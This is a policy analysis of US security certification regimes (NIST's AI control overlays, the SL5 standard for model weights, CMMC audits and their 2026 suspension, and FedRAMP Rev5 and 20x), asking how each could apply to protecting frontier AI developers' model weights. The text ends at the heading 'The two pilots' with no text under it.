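Since 2025, NIST has been developing overlays that adapt SP 800-53 to AI. An overlay keeps the catalog's controls and adds settings and guidance for a particular kind of system. One of the project's five proposed use cases covers security controls for AI developers, and the project lists model weights among the components to protect. In October 2026, NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* because an executive order had required agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

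The work has gone slowly. NIST planned to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. When it updated the project page in October 2026, the newest text there was still an annotated outline from January, which covered predictive AI. In the outline, NIST (2026) assumed that an organization already had the moderate baseline in place, and it invited other suggestions. The moderate baseline is a reasonable starting point for a company adopting an AI tool, but a low one for a developer worried about foreign intelligence services. NIST also says the overlays will be optional.

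The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is meant to defend against operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Its publisher, the SL5 Task Force, is a nonprofit effort that includes security engineers from AI labs, government specialists and data center operators. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

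Version 0.1, from March 2026, is a partial overlay with 43 controls in 10 families. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. A complete version would build on DoD's Impact Level 6, the cloud standard for information classified as Secret, which incorporates FedRAMP High.

The draft overlay is much more specific than SP 800-53, the catalog it builds on. SP 800-53 calls for a provider to "prevent the exfiltration of information". The overlay adds a physical limit on the data that can leave a "Weight Enclave", an isolated zone for the systems that need direct access to weights. Each enclave occupies a single facility, inside a larger network with no outside connections. Only signed and tested code runs there, so a researcher can't open an interactive coding session. Two people must authorize critical operations on the weights, which restores the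 dual authorization that DoD left out of CMMC Level 3.

Some of these controls may prove unworkable. Enclaves in different facilities are not allowed to connect directly, and any transfer above the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. The task force acknowledges that this could rule out training one model across several sites. It also has no proven way to detect malicious content hidden in training data, and it doubts that private background checks are good enough against a state.

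The draft is also designed for a lab that uses its models internally to automate research. The network it describes has no publicly accessible parts, so the copies that serve paying customers would need a different setup. For those copies, RAND proposes a sealed hardware device that runs the model but cannot output its weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no existing implementation of such a device.

Government rules require official accreditation for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. The draft borrows many of their construction requirements but lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify the result. The task force lists as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

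## How CMMC checks contractors, and why its outside audits were suspended

Up to Level 2, CMMC added checks but no new protections. DoD planned to make many contractors that hold CUI hire an outside assessor instead of judging their own compliance. Since the suspension in July 2026, DoD has gone back mainly to self-assessment, at least temporarily.

### The evidence against self-assessment

The duty to protect CUI comes from DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in DoD's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. A contractor that keeps CUI on its own systems must implement SP 800-171 and report cyber incidents. From March 2015 through June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 incidents, including stolen laptops and intruders on their networks.

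Those figures come from the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), which remains the main evidence that self-assessment failed. The Secretary of Defense requested the audit. The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with DoD contracts worth $1 million or more, then dropped 17 because their contracts had expired, their contracts involved no CUI, or the CUI stayed on government systems. They examined the other nine, plus a tenth carried over from an earlier audit.

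All nine firms had deficiencies. Across the group, the auditors found problems with multifactor authentication, password strength, unfixed vulnerabilities, CUI on removable drives, and staff access that did not match job duties. Some firms also poorly supervised the outside companies that ran their network defenses.

Nine firms are a small sample from thousands, and they were not chosen at random. In a random sample, finding deficiencies at all nine would imply, with 95 percent confidence, that at least about 70 percent of such contractors had them. The standard is also so long that even a well-run company might miss one requirement. The kinds of deficiencies are more informative than the count, because weak passwords and missing multifactor authentication are basic failures that a firm should notice in an honest self-assessment.

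The auditors were at least as critical of DoD. Its contracting offices had no process for verifying contractors' security before awarding a contract, did not consistently mark documents containing CUI, and did not always know which contracts involved it. In one case, neither a contractor nor the responsible agency acted promptly after classified information spilled onto unclassified systems, and the information stayed on a commercial cloud and a webmail server for almost two years. Outside assessors could not have fixed these failures at DoD, since they can only check systems that someone has identified as holding CUI.

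DoD did not accept all of the criticism. Its chief information officer's staff rejected a 15-character minimum password length, arguing that federal CUI rules prohibited DoD from imposing it. When the DoD Office of Inspector General published the audit, 25 of its 49 recommendations were unresolved. An interim rule in 2020 introduced a framework for assessing contractors, but it did not apply to existing contracts. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022), which covered academic and research contractors, warned that security problems at firms with older contracts could therefore go undetected.

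The nonprofit that accredits CMMC's assessor firms had a similar experience with its own systems, which must meet the same 110 requirements. The Cyber AB (2026) told DoD that its self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor and attention to detail" that a practice assessment and then DoD's own inspection later provided. It blamed a conflict of interest, because IT staff who report a gap to their bosses may seem to be confessing to poor work. The Cyber AB has a stake in outside audits, but here it was admitting its own failings. Security staff at an AI developer would face the same pressure, and probably more if a bad result could delay a model's release.

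### A Level 2 assessment, step by step

In the full version of Level 2, a contractor hires a third-party assessor. DoD has stopped requiring that version, but contractors still use the same requirements and scoring when they assess themselves.

The contractor first sorts its equipment into the scoping categories and writes a system security plan that describes every system in scope. The assessor cannot complete the assessment without an up-to-date plan. The contractor must also work out which of its outside providers count as cloud services and so fall under the FedRAMP requirement. The Cyber AB complains that contractors have to make this technical decision without enough guidance.

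Next, the contractor chooses an assessor firm from an online marketplace. The firm must have authorization from The Cyber AB and have passed a Level 2 assessment by DoD inspectors. It must assign at least three certified assessors, one of them for quality assurance, and each must pass a government background investigation. The contractor picks and pays the firm, which gives the firm a reason to be lenient. CMMC's safeguards against this include a code of professional conduct, which The Cyber AB enforces.

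The assessors then work through the objectives and mark each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *CMMC Scoring Methodology* prescribes. Evidence must be in final form, so a policy that management has not approved does not count, even if employees already follow it.

The rule lets an assessor mark a requirement as met despite a lasting exception, such as test equipment that the firm cannot fully secure, if the security plan describes the exception. A requirement with a temporary deficiency also counts as met if the firm has a proper plan to fix the deficiency and can show progress. Much therefore depends on what the assessor judges to be temporary.

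### How the score works

A contractor starts with 110 points and loses points for each unmet requirement. The scoring rule groups the 110 requirements by point value as follows.

| Points lost | What the gap could lead to | Number of requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Significant exploitation of the network, or theft of CUI | 42 | Blocking network traffic by default |
| 3 | A specific and confined effect | 14 | Least privilege |
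| 1 | A limited or indirect effect | 51 | Controlling where CUI flows |
| 3 or 5 | Depends on how much the firm has done | 2 | Multifactor authentication |
| None | No assessment is possible | 1 | System security plan |

Only the two variable requirements allow partial credit. A company loses three points if it has multifactor authentication only for remote and privileged users, and five if it has none. It loses three points if its encryption lacks federal validation, and five if it has no encryption. Scores can be negative, and a company that had written its security plan and done nothing else would score minus 203.

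A contractor with two five-point gaps, three three-point gaps and four one-point gaps loses 10, 9 and 4 points, which leaves 87 out of 110. Under the Department of Defense rule, a firm with unmet requirements can receive a temporary "conditional" status only if it scores at least 80 percent of the maximum, or 88, so this contractor falls one point short.

Fixing one of the small gaps would bring the score to 88, but the contractor would still fail. It may not defer any gap worth more than one point, with a single exception for encryption that is in use but not validated. Five one-point requirements are also off limits:

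- controlling connections to outside systems;
- controlling what the firm posts on public systems;
- escorting visitors;
- keeping logs of physical access;
- managing keys, badges and other physical access devices.

All five are among the basic protections in Level 1, where a firm can't defer anything. A firm can't defer its security plan either. In practice, a conditional pass means a firm has met all the serious requirements and has at most 22 minor gaps. The contractor in the example would have to close its five larger gaps first, which would raise its score to 106.

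These point values would need revision before anyone applied them to model weights. Controlling where CUI flows is worth one point. The equivalent for an AI developer would be controlling how weights move between training, research and serving systems, which is a central part of securing them. A developer that neglected this would lose one point and could postpone the fix, whereas a missing log of physical access would prevent it from passing. Some related requirements, including blocking traffic by default, are worth five points, so a developer with a completely open network would still fail. But a developer that blocked outside traffic and let researchers copy weights freely inside its network might pass.

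### After the score

Conditional status lasts 180 days. The contractor must list its open gaps in a plan of action and close them within that time, and a further assessment must confirm that it has done so. According to the Department of War, the final status then runs for three years from the date of the conditional one, so a slow repair does not earn extra time. A company official must also affirm compliance every year, or the status lapses. (A false affirmation can lead to a fraud claim.)

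Between assessments, the contractor has to keep its systems as the assessors saw them. A firm that makes a significant change to its network must pay for a complete new assessment, even if the old one is only a few months old. The Cyber AB acknowledges that this discourages firms from modernizing and wants assessors to be able to check only the changes. The problem would be much bigger for a frontier AI developer, which may add data centers and replace hardware several times in three years, so its certificate could soon describe systems it no longer used.

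### Who does Level 3

DoD does Level 3 assessments itself through the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, part of the agency that manages its contracts. The center also assesses The Cyber AB and the firms that want to become Level 2 assessors, as *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) explains. That report is from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

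A contractor cannot begin a Level 3 assessment until it has a perfect score on an outside Level 2 assessment covering the same systems. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, each worth one point regardless of its importance. The result lasts three years, and the contractor must affirm each year that it still complies.

Level 3 is the part of CMMC closest to a check designed for AI developers. It is meant to protect against highly capable attackers, and its assessors work for the government and do not depend on the contractor for business. It also does not rely on contractors' own scores at the lower level. But the suspension also covered Level 3.

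### Too few assessors for too many contractors

DoD expected roughly 80,000 contractors to need an outside Level 2 assessment. In December 2025, GAO counted 92 authorized assessor firms and 633 certified assessors. By August 2026, The Cyber AB reported over 110 firms and over 1,100 assessors.

With 110 firms and a three-year cycle, each firm would have to complete about 240 assessments a year, or roughly one every working day. If the assessors worked in teams of three, each team would have to finish an assessment every five days, including weekends. That pace is hard to imagine for work that involves interviews, tests and hundreds of objectives. Experts interviewed for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the program needed thousands of assessors rather than around 100, partly to reduce waiting times and fees.

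The actual pace was far lower. About 2,000 contractors earned Level 2 certificates between early 2025 and August 2026, while the rate needed to cover 80,000 contractors would have produced about 40,000 in a year and a half. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the program, because most contractors did not yet need a certificate. The number of assessors also grew by more than 70 percent in eight months, and the Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028, when DoD's phased introduction was due to finish.

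DoD had not planned for a shortage of private assessors. Its officials told GAO that they had not assessed the risk because the supply of assessors was outside the department's control, and that they could waive assessments if necessary. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the shortage and that issuing many of them could defeat the program's purpose. DoD agreed in March 2026 to analyze such risks, and suspended the audits four months later.

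DoD caused some of the shortage itself. An assessor's background investigation takes several months, although contractors' employees handle CUI every day without undergoing one. The Cyber AB proposed replacing the investigations with commercial checks and reducing the minimum team from three assessors to two. Together, these changes might have increased capacity considerably, but not enough to close the gap by November 2026.

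There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a regulator would not have to create an industry of assessors before its rules could take effect, as it would for CMMC. With the equivalent of 50 full-time inspectors, it could send ten people to each of ten developers for six months every year, a far deeper inspection than CMMC's. Finding those inspectors might be hard, since they would need to understand AI chips, data center networks and the methods of foreign intelligence services, and AI companies would be competing to hire them.

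### The suspension of July 13, 2026

CMMC's first phase mostly used self-assessment. The second, due to begin on November 10, 2026, would have required outside Level 2 assessments in most new contracts involving CUI. On July 13, DoD suspended that phase and all later milestones with immediate effect (Department of War, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026).

According to the law firm Taft's *DoW Review Pauses Parts of the CMMC Program* (2026), a memorandum went further than stopping the next phase and told program managers not to require any new outside assessments at Level 2 or any at Level 3. It told them to remove such requirements from open solicitations as soon as practicable and from existing contracts at the next convenient point. DoD also stopped processing waivers of outside assessments.

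| Level | Who checks under the full program | What DoD can require during the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The contractor, every year | The same |
| 2, for some CUI | The contractor, every three years | The same |
| 2, for defense-related CUI | A third-party assessor, every three years | Self-assessment, with government inspections of selected firms |
| 3 | DoD's assessment center, every three years | No new Level 3 assessments |

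Contractors still have the same duty to protect CUI and are still liable for false statements about their scores. Taft adds that large contractors may have required outside assessments in their own subcontracts, and DoD's suspension does not automatically remove those requirements. DoD pointed firms to "Brilliant at the Basics", a list of ten standards for office and factory systems, as a practical benchmark, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026).

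DoD's main reason was the burden on small companies. It cited Small Business Administration reports and said that compliance costs were driving innovative firms out of defense work. Michael Duffey, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, described firms "drowning in peacetime paperwork" when DoD needed them to build faster. Kirsten Davies, DoD's chief information officer, also said there were not enough assessors to meet the November deadline (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). Given that shortage, some delay was probably unavoidable whatever DoD thought about costs.

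### The consultation and the task force

DoD gave a task force 60 days to review the whole program. Its members included leaders from acquisition, intelligence and security, the chief information officer's staff, and the general counsel's office, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). DoD also asked contractors and assessors which requirements cost the most, which did the most good, and how it might credit commercial security products that firms already used.

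It received over 1,100 responses, totaling more than 10,000 pages, and over 3,000 people attended meetings around the country. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, Davies said that more than half of the respondents favored pausing the program and seeking some level of reform. That figure does not show how many wanted to abolish outside audits, because supporters of reform include the Cyber AB, which insists on keeping them. The respondents also chose to take part, and firms that found CMMC painful had the strongest reason to write.

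Many complaints concerned CUI. Staff of DoD's chief information officer reported that inconsistent marking by government offices was a primary problem for suppliers, much as the auditors had found in 2019. Respondents asked for disciplined marking and clearer guidance on common types of data. Universities asked for more flexible requirements and better access to DoD's compliance experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

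Early in the review, Davies would not say whether DoD might drop outside assessments entirely. She told ExecutiveGov that the outcome could be "everything from an overhaul to small tweaks", and she hoped to publish the report soon after its expected completion in late September. On October 27, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-standing problems.

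DoD could suspend the audits with memoranda, but changing the program permanently would probably require new federal rulemaking. The Cyber AB warned that the assessor firms, which had already gone through a three-year pause for the previous rules, might not survive another long wait. These firms had hired and trained people because they expected audits to be mandatory. If they close, DoD will find it harder to resume the audits.

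### The argument over outside audits

The Cyber AB first argues that accredited private firms should inspect contractors because the two alternatives fall short. DoD tried trusting contractors, but the 2019 audit found gaps even though firms risked fraud claims for false statements. Government inspection works, in The Cyber AB's view, but DoD could not build an inspection force large enough for the whole industry.

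In response to the complaint about small businesses, The Cyber AB notes that about 80 percent of assessor firms are small businesses and have met the same 110 requirements. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because these firms specialize in cybersecurity and a machine shop with one IT employee starts from a very different position. Some would-be assessors also failed their own assessments.

In Defense One's *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Katie Arrington, the former DoD official who led the creation of CMMC, argues instead for leaving the security standard alone and fixing DoD's decisions about who must meet it. Two subcontractors doing nearly the same work can face very different assessments, because officials decide by hand what counts as CUI and often can't see how data moves down the supply chain. Some small firms pay for heavy assessments of data that is not really CUI, while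 others handle sensitive data under lighter rules. She proposes using AI tools to flag likely CUI in contracts, with an official making the final decision, and offering small firms government loans for security improvements.

Besides objecting to the cost, Davies argued in September that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment shows a contractor's security at a single moment while attackers keep changing their methods. She also criticized CMMC for concentrating on data and neglecting factory machines, which an attacker could stop without stealing anything.

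Both criticisms have merit, but neither is a reason to prefer self-assessment. A self-assessment every three years also captures a single moment, and nobody independent checks it. The Cyber AB accepts much of what Davies said. It suggests penetration tests, security requirements for factory equipment, and continuous monitoring between assessments. It also agrees that SP 800-171 demands too much paperwork, because it wrote documents of its own in a particular style after advisers recommended the wording for passing. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who should do the checking and how much small firms can bear.

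The case for pausing outside audits is weaker for AI developers. Most of them are not small, and there are few enough that inspecting them would not cause a shortage of assessors on CMMC's scale. Arrington's complaint about unclear labels would also matter less, because a developer generally knows which files contain its model weights. But Davies's point about checks that cover only a single moment applies more strongly to AI developers, because they rebuild their systems so often.

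The Cyber AB rules out government inspection because DoD would have to inspect tens of thousands of firms. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a government could check them with its own inspectors, as DoD did for Level 3, and would not need assessors whom the developers choose and pay.

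## How the original FedRAMP authorization works, how long it takes and what it costs

Unlike CMMC, FedRAMP lets many agencies share one assessment. It calls its original authorization process Rev5, after the fifth revision of the NIST control catalog it uses. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the program will accept no new Rev5 applications after June 11, 2027. FedRAMP expects to keep existing Rev5 certifications active until at least the end of 2028.

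### From impact level to monthly reports

GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes the usual route to an authorization. With the monitoring that follows, it runs roughly like this:

1. The provider works out the service's impact level, which determines its baseline (Low, Moderate or High). In April 2023, about 76 percent of the authorizations in use at major agencies were Moderate.
2. The provider finds a sponsor, an agency that wants the service enough to carry out the first government review. It can hire an assessor for a readiness check beforehand, which may reassure a hesitant agency.
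3. The provider writes a system security plan that covers each control in the baseline.
4. A third-party assessor, which the provider chooses and pays, tests the controls and reports the results. The provider lists the gaps in a plan of action.
5. The sponsor reviews the documents, asks for fixes and decides whether it can accept the remaining risk. If so, it issues an authority to operate and can start using the service.
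6. FedRAMP's central office reviews the assessment, and the provider fixes any remaining problems. The office then lists the service as authorized.
7. The provider scans for vulnerabilities every month and reports the open ones to its agency customers. An assessor retests a core set of controls every year.

The sponsor can therefore be running the service for months or years before the central office finishes its review.

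FedRAMP now thinks its detailed rules held some providers back. If a baseline called for a task every 30 days, providers wrote 30 days into their security plans, even when their commercial service did the task daily. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) announced the removal of most of these fixed values. FedRAMP offered no data on how often this happened, but any list of minimum requirements could plausibly have the same effect.

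### The board that closed

Until 2024, a provider could also apply to the Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA). The board picked services it expected to be valuable across government, reviewed them in depth and issued a provisional authorization. It never handled many services, and 191 of the 217 with authorizations issued or reissued from 2020 to 2022 had come through agencies instead. FedRAMP (2025) reports that the board authorized fewer than 26 services in its last four years.

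The FedRAMP Authorization Act of December 2022 provided for a replacement, the FedRAMP Board. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set up the board in May 2024 with seven members (Edwards, 2024, *OMB Establishes FedRAMP Board*). The board sets requirements but takes no part in approving individual services.

In July 2024, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-15, which replaced the 2011 policy that had created FedRAMP. The memorandum allows FedRAMP's director to authorize a service that has no sponsor, but FedRAMP still had to build that route, and the old board had already stopped work. In September 2024, Nancy Mace, a Republican member of Congress, complained that GSA had left companies "in limbo" after they had spent time and money on the old route.

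### "Do once, use many times"

GSA's slogan for FedRAMP is "do once, use many times". A second agency still issues its own authorization, but it can rely on the documents from the first review. By April 2023, the 24 largest agencies had 1,478 authorizations, 60 percent more than in July 2019. These covered about 300 services, or roughly five authorizations per service, so agencies were sharing a good deal of work.

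The 2022 act strengthened this arrangement by requiring agencies to presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate. Under M-24-15, an agency can ask for more only if it has a "demonstrable need" or finds the existing documents "wholly or substantially deficient". If it redoes the work, it must record why. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, complained in December 2023 that FedRAMP had failed to reduce duplicated effort.

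An agency sometimes has good reason to be wary of another agency's authorization documents. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) examined ten sets of these documents at four agencies. Three of the agencies had security plans that lacked some required information about controls, and none of the four had complete plans for fixing known weaknesses. Reviews after authorization can also be incomplete. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) found that four agencies had only partly carried out key cloud security practices for five of the eight systems it examined.

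Agencies also bypassed FedRAMP, although OMB had required them to use it since 2014. In the 2019 audit, 15 of 24 agencies said they did not always use the program. One of them used 90 unauthorized services, and the other 14 used a total of 157. Nine agencies, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP, told OMB that they were still using unauthorized services in the first quarter of fiscal 2023.

The true number was probably higher. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs were not among the nine, but both told GAO they had used unauthorized services. They said some of these services met specialized needs and others predated FedRAMP. GAO partly blamed OMB, which had not adequately monitored whether agencies complied.

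### Why sponsors are hard to find

The sponsoring agency pays for a review that every other agency can then use, so each agency has a reason to wait for another to go first. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, said in July 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used.

GAO heard similar complaints when it sent questionnaires to six agencies and 13 providers for its 2024 report. Five of the agencies said they lacked the money, staff or time to sponsor a service. Four providers had struggled to find a sponsor, and some had met agencies that wanted the product but did not want to review it. Since August 2026, FedRAMP has let a limited group of Rev5 applicants apply without a sponsor, including some that lost theirs.

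A regime for frontier AI developers could avoid the sponsor problem by having the regulator do the first review, even if no agency wanted to buy the model.

### How long it takes

By its own account, FedRAMP was in crisis when fiscal 2025 began in October 2024. Nearly 90 services were waiting for central review, but the program planned to complete only 50 that year. FedRAMP (2025) reported that final authorization took more than a year and sometimes close to two. It expected the entire process to take a newcomer two or three years, if the newcomer could find a sponsor at all. The program had authorized only a little over 350 services in 13 years.

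The queue then shrank quickly. FedRAMP completed 131 Rev5 authorizations in fiscal 2025, up from the 49 that FedScoop reported for the year before. By July 2025 the average queue was under 15 services, according to FedRAMP (2025), and by September FedRAMP had cut final review to under 30 days.

Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reported GSA's estimate that authorizations took about five weeks. That estimate appears to cover only the central review, which comes after a provider has found a sponsor, written its security plan, hired an assessor and passed the agency's review.

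FedRAMP cleared the backlog partly by moving nearly all its staff onto it. Reviewers also stopped trying to eliminate all risk themselves and concentrated on whether agencies had enough information to judge the risk. Some of the gain in speed therefore came from a less demanding review. It is unknown whether the services approved this way are any less secure.

### What it costs

GAO's 2024 report is the best public source on cost, but its figures are rough. GAO sampled 13 providers, choosing eight at random and the other five because agencies used their services most. The sample was too small to represent all providers or agencies, and GAO did not check the estimates independently.

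Five of the six agencies estimated what they spent sponsoring 59 services from 2020 to 2022. The sixth, the Department of Labor, had not tracked its costs.

| Sponsoring agency | Services with an estimate | Estimated cost to the agency per service |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 27 | About $380,000 on average |
| Health and Human Services, department level | 16 | About $69,000 on average |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 2 | $16,000 on average |
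| Homeland Security | 7 | $12,000 to $378,000 |
| Treasury | 5 | $205,000 to $706,000 |
| Small Business Administration | 2 | About $18,000 on average |

Much of this spread comes from differences in how agencies calculated their costs. Several multiplied an average number of hours by an average wage. The Treasury used project and budget records, which may have included costs that the others missed, but it also counted the cost of authorizing its own systems that relied on the service. Sponsorship can still be expensive. Based on its own average cost, Veterans Affairs spent about $10 million on 27 services.

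Providers paid considerably more. Eight reported costs between $300,000 and $3.7 million, totaling about $12.4 million. Four of them left out their own labor and contractors, so the low end is probably an underestimate. One provider's figure of $367,000 covered only the assessor's fee. A small business that also counted staff, contractors and infrastructure changes reported $3 million.

Many companies designed their services for commercial customers, so rebuilding them to meet federal requirements is expensive. Eight providers told GAO that meeting the requirements was costly and slow, and four said they had to duplicate functions such as vulnerability management in a separate government environment. Two providers found that assessors interpreted the requirements inconsistently, which could add to the costs.

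OMB could not tell whether FedRAMP was saving money, because it had asked agencies only for their total spending on cloud security. M-24-15 now requires agencies to report the cost of issuing authorizations. GAO closed its recommendation because of that requirement, though requiring agencies to report costs does not guarantee reliable figures.

### Microsoft's GCC High

Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. The news organization ProPublica reconstructed the history of GCC High's authorization from internal FedRAMP records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

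The Justice Department sponsored Microsoft's GCC High, authorized it in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP's central review began that April. GAO had recently found that agencies' reviews were sometimes poor, and FedRAMP had started to examine new applications more closely. Its reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypted data moving between servers, and agreed to start with the email service alone. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out those details. Reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely provided them.

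A former reviewer said that Microsoft's assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately told FedRAMP they could not get the information they needed either. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to raise such concerns in confidence because they might not want to put them in a report for a paying client.

In October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director ended the review of GCC High and told Microsoft that it would have to start again. Microsoft objected, and at a meeting that December the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sided with the company. By then her department depended on GCC High, as did defense contractors such as Boeing. Other agencies also depended on it, having taken Justice's authorization as a sign that the product met federal standards.

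A new FedRAMP director restarted the review of GCC High in 2024 with a different team. The team got through only two of the package's many services and found fundamental problems with scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them on time. It reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". It still favored authorization with conditions, partly because a refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". FedRAMP authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024, and attached a report warning agencies of unknown risks.

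Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, never received the team's critical findings and has met the conditions. John Bergin, its main contact with FedRAMP, said there was no standard for the diagrams and argued that FedRAMP should have raised its doubts with the assessors it had accredited. Kratos stands by its assessment and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. Coalfire and the Justice Department declined to answer questions.

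Rogers joined Microsoft in 2025. The company says that her hiring was unrelated to the authorization and that she stands by her department's evaluation. GSA did not answer questions about GCC High but told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. That position is hard to reconcile with M-24-15, which calls for a program that can "analyze and validate" providers' security claims.

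ProPublica's account relies heavily on unnamed reviewers, and it does not show that anyone broke into GCC High. But the team's written summary is strong evidence that FedRAMP approved a service whose security its reviewers felt unable to judge.

The gaps in the paperwork also mattered in practice. In 2025, Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft used engineers based in China to maintain its government systems, although the department barred non-citizens from such work without a waiver. Microsoft acknowledged that its security plan had not mentioned these engineers, but said it had told Justice officials before 2020. It has since ended the practice.

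### Refusing a supplier that agencies already use

FedRAMP was in the strongest position to refuse GCC High in early 2020, when few agencies relied on the product. More agencies adopted it during each year of inconclusive review, which made refusal harder for the government, while Microsoft could keep selling. Reviewers could have set a deadline for the diagrams, or barred new agencies from adopting the product until Microsoft supplied them. The bar would have put pressure on Microsoft without cutting off the Justice Department's email.

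Agencies are now adopting products from a few AI developers. By November 2026, Google, OpenAI and Perplexity had certifications under FedRAMP's new process, some from its pilot phase, and Anthropic had begun the process (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). For now, the government is probably less dependent on any one of them than the Justice Department was on Microsoft. An agency that uses a chatbot to summarize documents can switch to a competitor's much more easily than it can move every employee's email and files. Switching will become harder as agencies build software around a particular model, or if one model is clearly better at work they consider vital.

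Having several suppliers helps a government only if some of them meet its security requirement. No developer appears to have reached SL5, so a government that required it now would have to reject every leading model or waive the rule. A requirement that rose in stages, with dates announced years ahead, would be easier to enforce.

Refusing authorization would also do little to protect the weights on a developer's research systems. To protect them, a regulator would need power over how the developer itself handles the weights, such as the power to stop it from copying them to a new data center until it fixed a serious weakness.

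One rule in M-24-15 could repeat the GCC High problem. It lets agencies try a new service under a temporary authorization for up to 12 months, or longer if the provider is "in-progress" toward a full authorization. GCC High was in progress for more than four and a half years. A temporary authorization for an AI developer would need a firm end date that an unfinished review could not extend, and agencies would need a replacement ready before then.

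## How FedRAMP 20x replaces written plans with automated evidence

In March 2025, GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a new way to certify cloud services that relies on data from a provider's running systems instead of a written plan. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a field report by an engineer who led several submissions to the 20x pilot, reports that a Rev5 security plan often runs to 800 pages or more. Such a plan takes a lot of staff time to write, and cloud companies change their systems so often that it may be out of date by the time an assessor reads it.

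A provider also applies directly to FedRAMP, without an agency sponsor.

### From controls to indicators

Under 20x, Key Security Indicators replace the control baseline. Each one is a short statement of something a secure service does, such as "Modifications to the cloud service offering are logged and monitored." FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 indicators under ten themes, including identity, logging, recovery and supply chain. Rev5's Moderate baseline has 323 controls, but the drop in numbers overstates the change because one indicator can relate to many controls. The one on least privilege lists more than 50.

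The provider decides how to achieve each outcome and how to measure it. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* guidance is "intentionally vague" about the expected activities and usually sets no numbers. FedRAMP hopes that providers will compete for agencies' business by showing better measurements.

Providers must also keep measuring after they are certified, which FedRAMP calls persistent validation. If someone turns off a protection in March, the data should show it that month rather than at the next annual assessment. The pilot's goal was to automate at least 80 percent of the requirements. Some will always need a person. For example, one indicator is whether a company's executives support its security goals, which no script can establish.

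### One indicator, from statement to result

Under the indicator on login methods, providers should use secure passwordless logins where feasible, and otherwise strong passwords with phishing-resistant multifactor authentication. This is stricter than CMMC, which accepts six-digit codes.

Under the old approach, an assessor might ask whether multifactor authentication was on and accept a screenshot as proof. The screenshot covers only one moment. Ryan Hoesing, FedRAMP's chief of staff, who gives this example in Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP 20x Is Recasting Compliance as Continuous Trust*, would rather know what percentage of logins follow the required process each day.

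Methods differ between companies, but a provider could produce that figure and get it to agencies like this:

1. Every day, a script asks the company's identity system for a list of accounts, the login methods each one allows, and the previous day's logins.
2. The script calculates the share of logins that used a passkey or hardware key. It also looks for anything the provider has defined as a failure, such as an administrator account that still accepts a code.
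3. It writes the result to a machine-readable file, along with the supporting data. In the first pilot, each result was true, false or partial.
4. A third-party assessor reads the script and checks that it measures what the provider claims. A script that queried only the main identity system, for example, would miss an old administrator account on a separate server.
5. FedRAMP's reviewers go through the package with the provider and the assessor. In the first pilot they also held tabletop exercises, in which the participants talk through an imagined incident.
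6. The provider posts the results in an online repository and keeps them up to date. Agencies can request access. FedRAMP's public marketplace shows only the service's certification and its level.

Some of the testing can be done with ready-made tools, such as Prowler's *FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators (KSIs)* package, which runs 160 checks on services hosted in Amazon's cloud.

In the first pilot, FedRAMP gave successful applicants a 12-month authorization and let them correct failing or partial results during that time. Teuscher argues that the goal is an accurate, current picture of risk, not a perfect score. CMMC, by contrast, requires a minimum score. The 20x approach gives agencies better information, but it protects them only if someone at the agency reads the results and is willing to reject a weak service.

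### The two pilots

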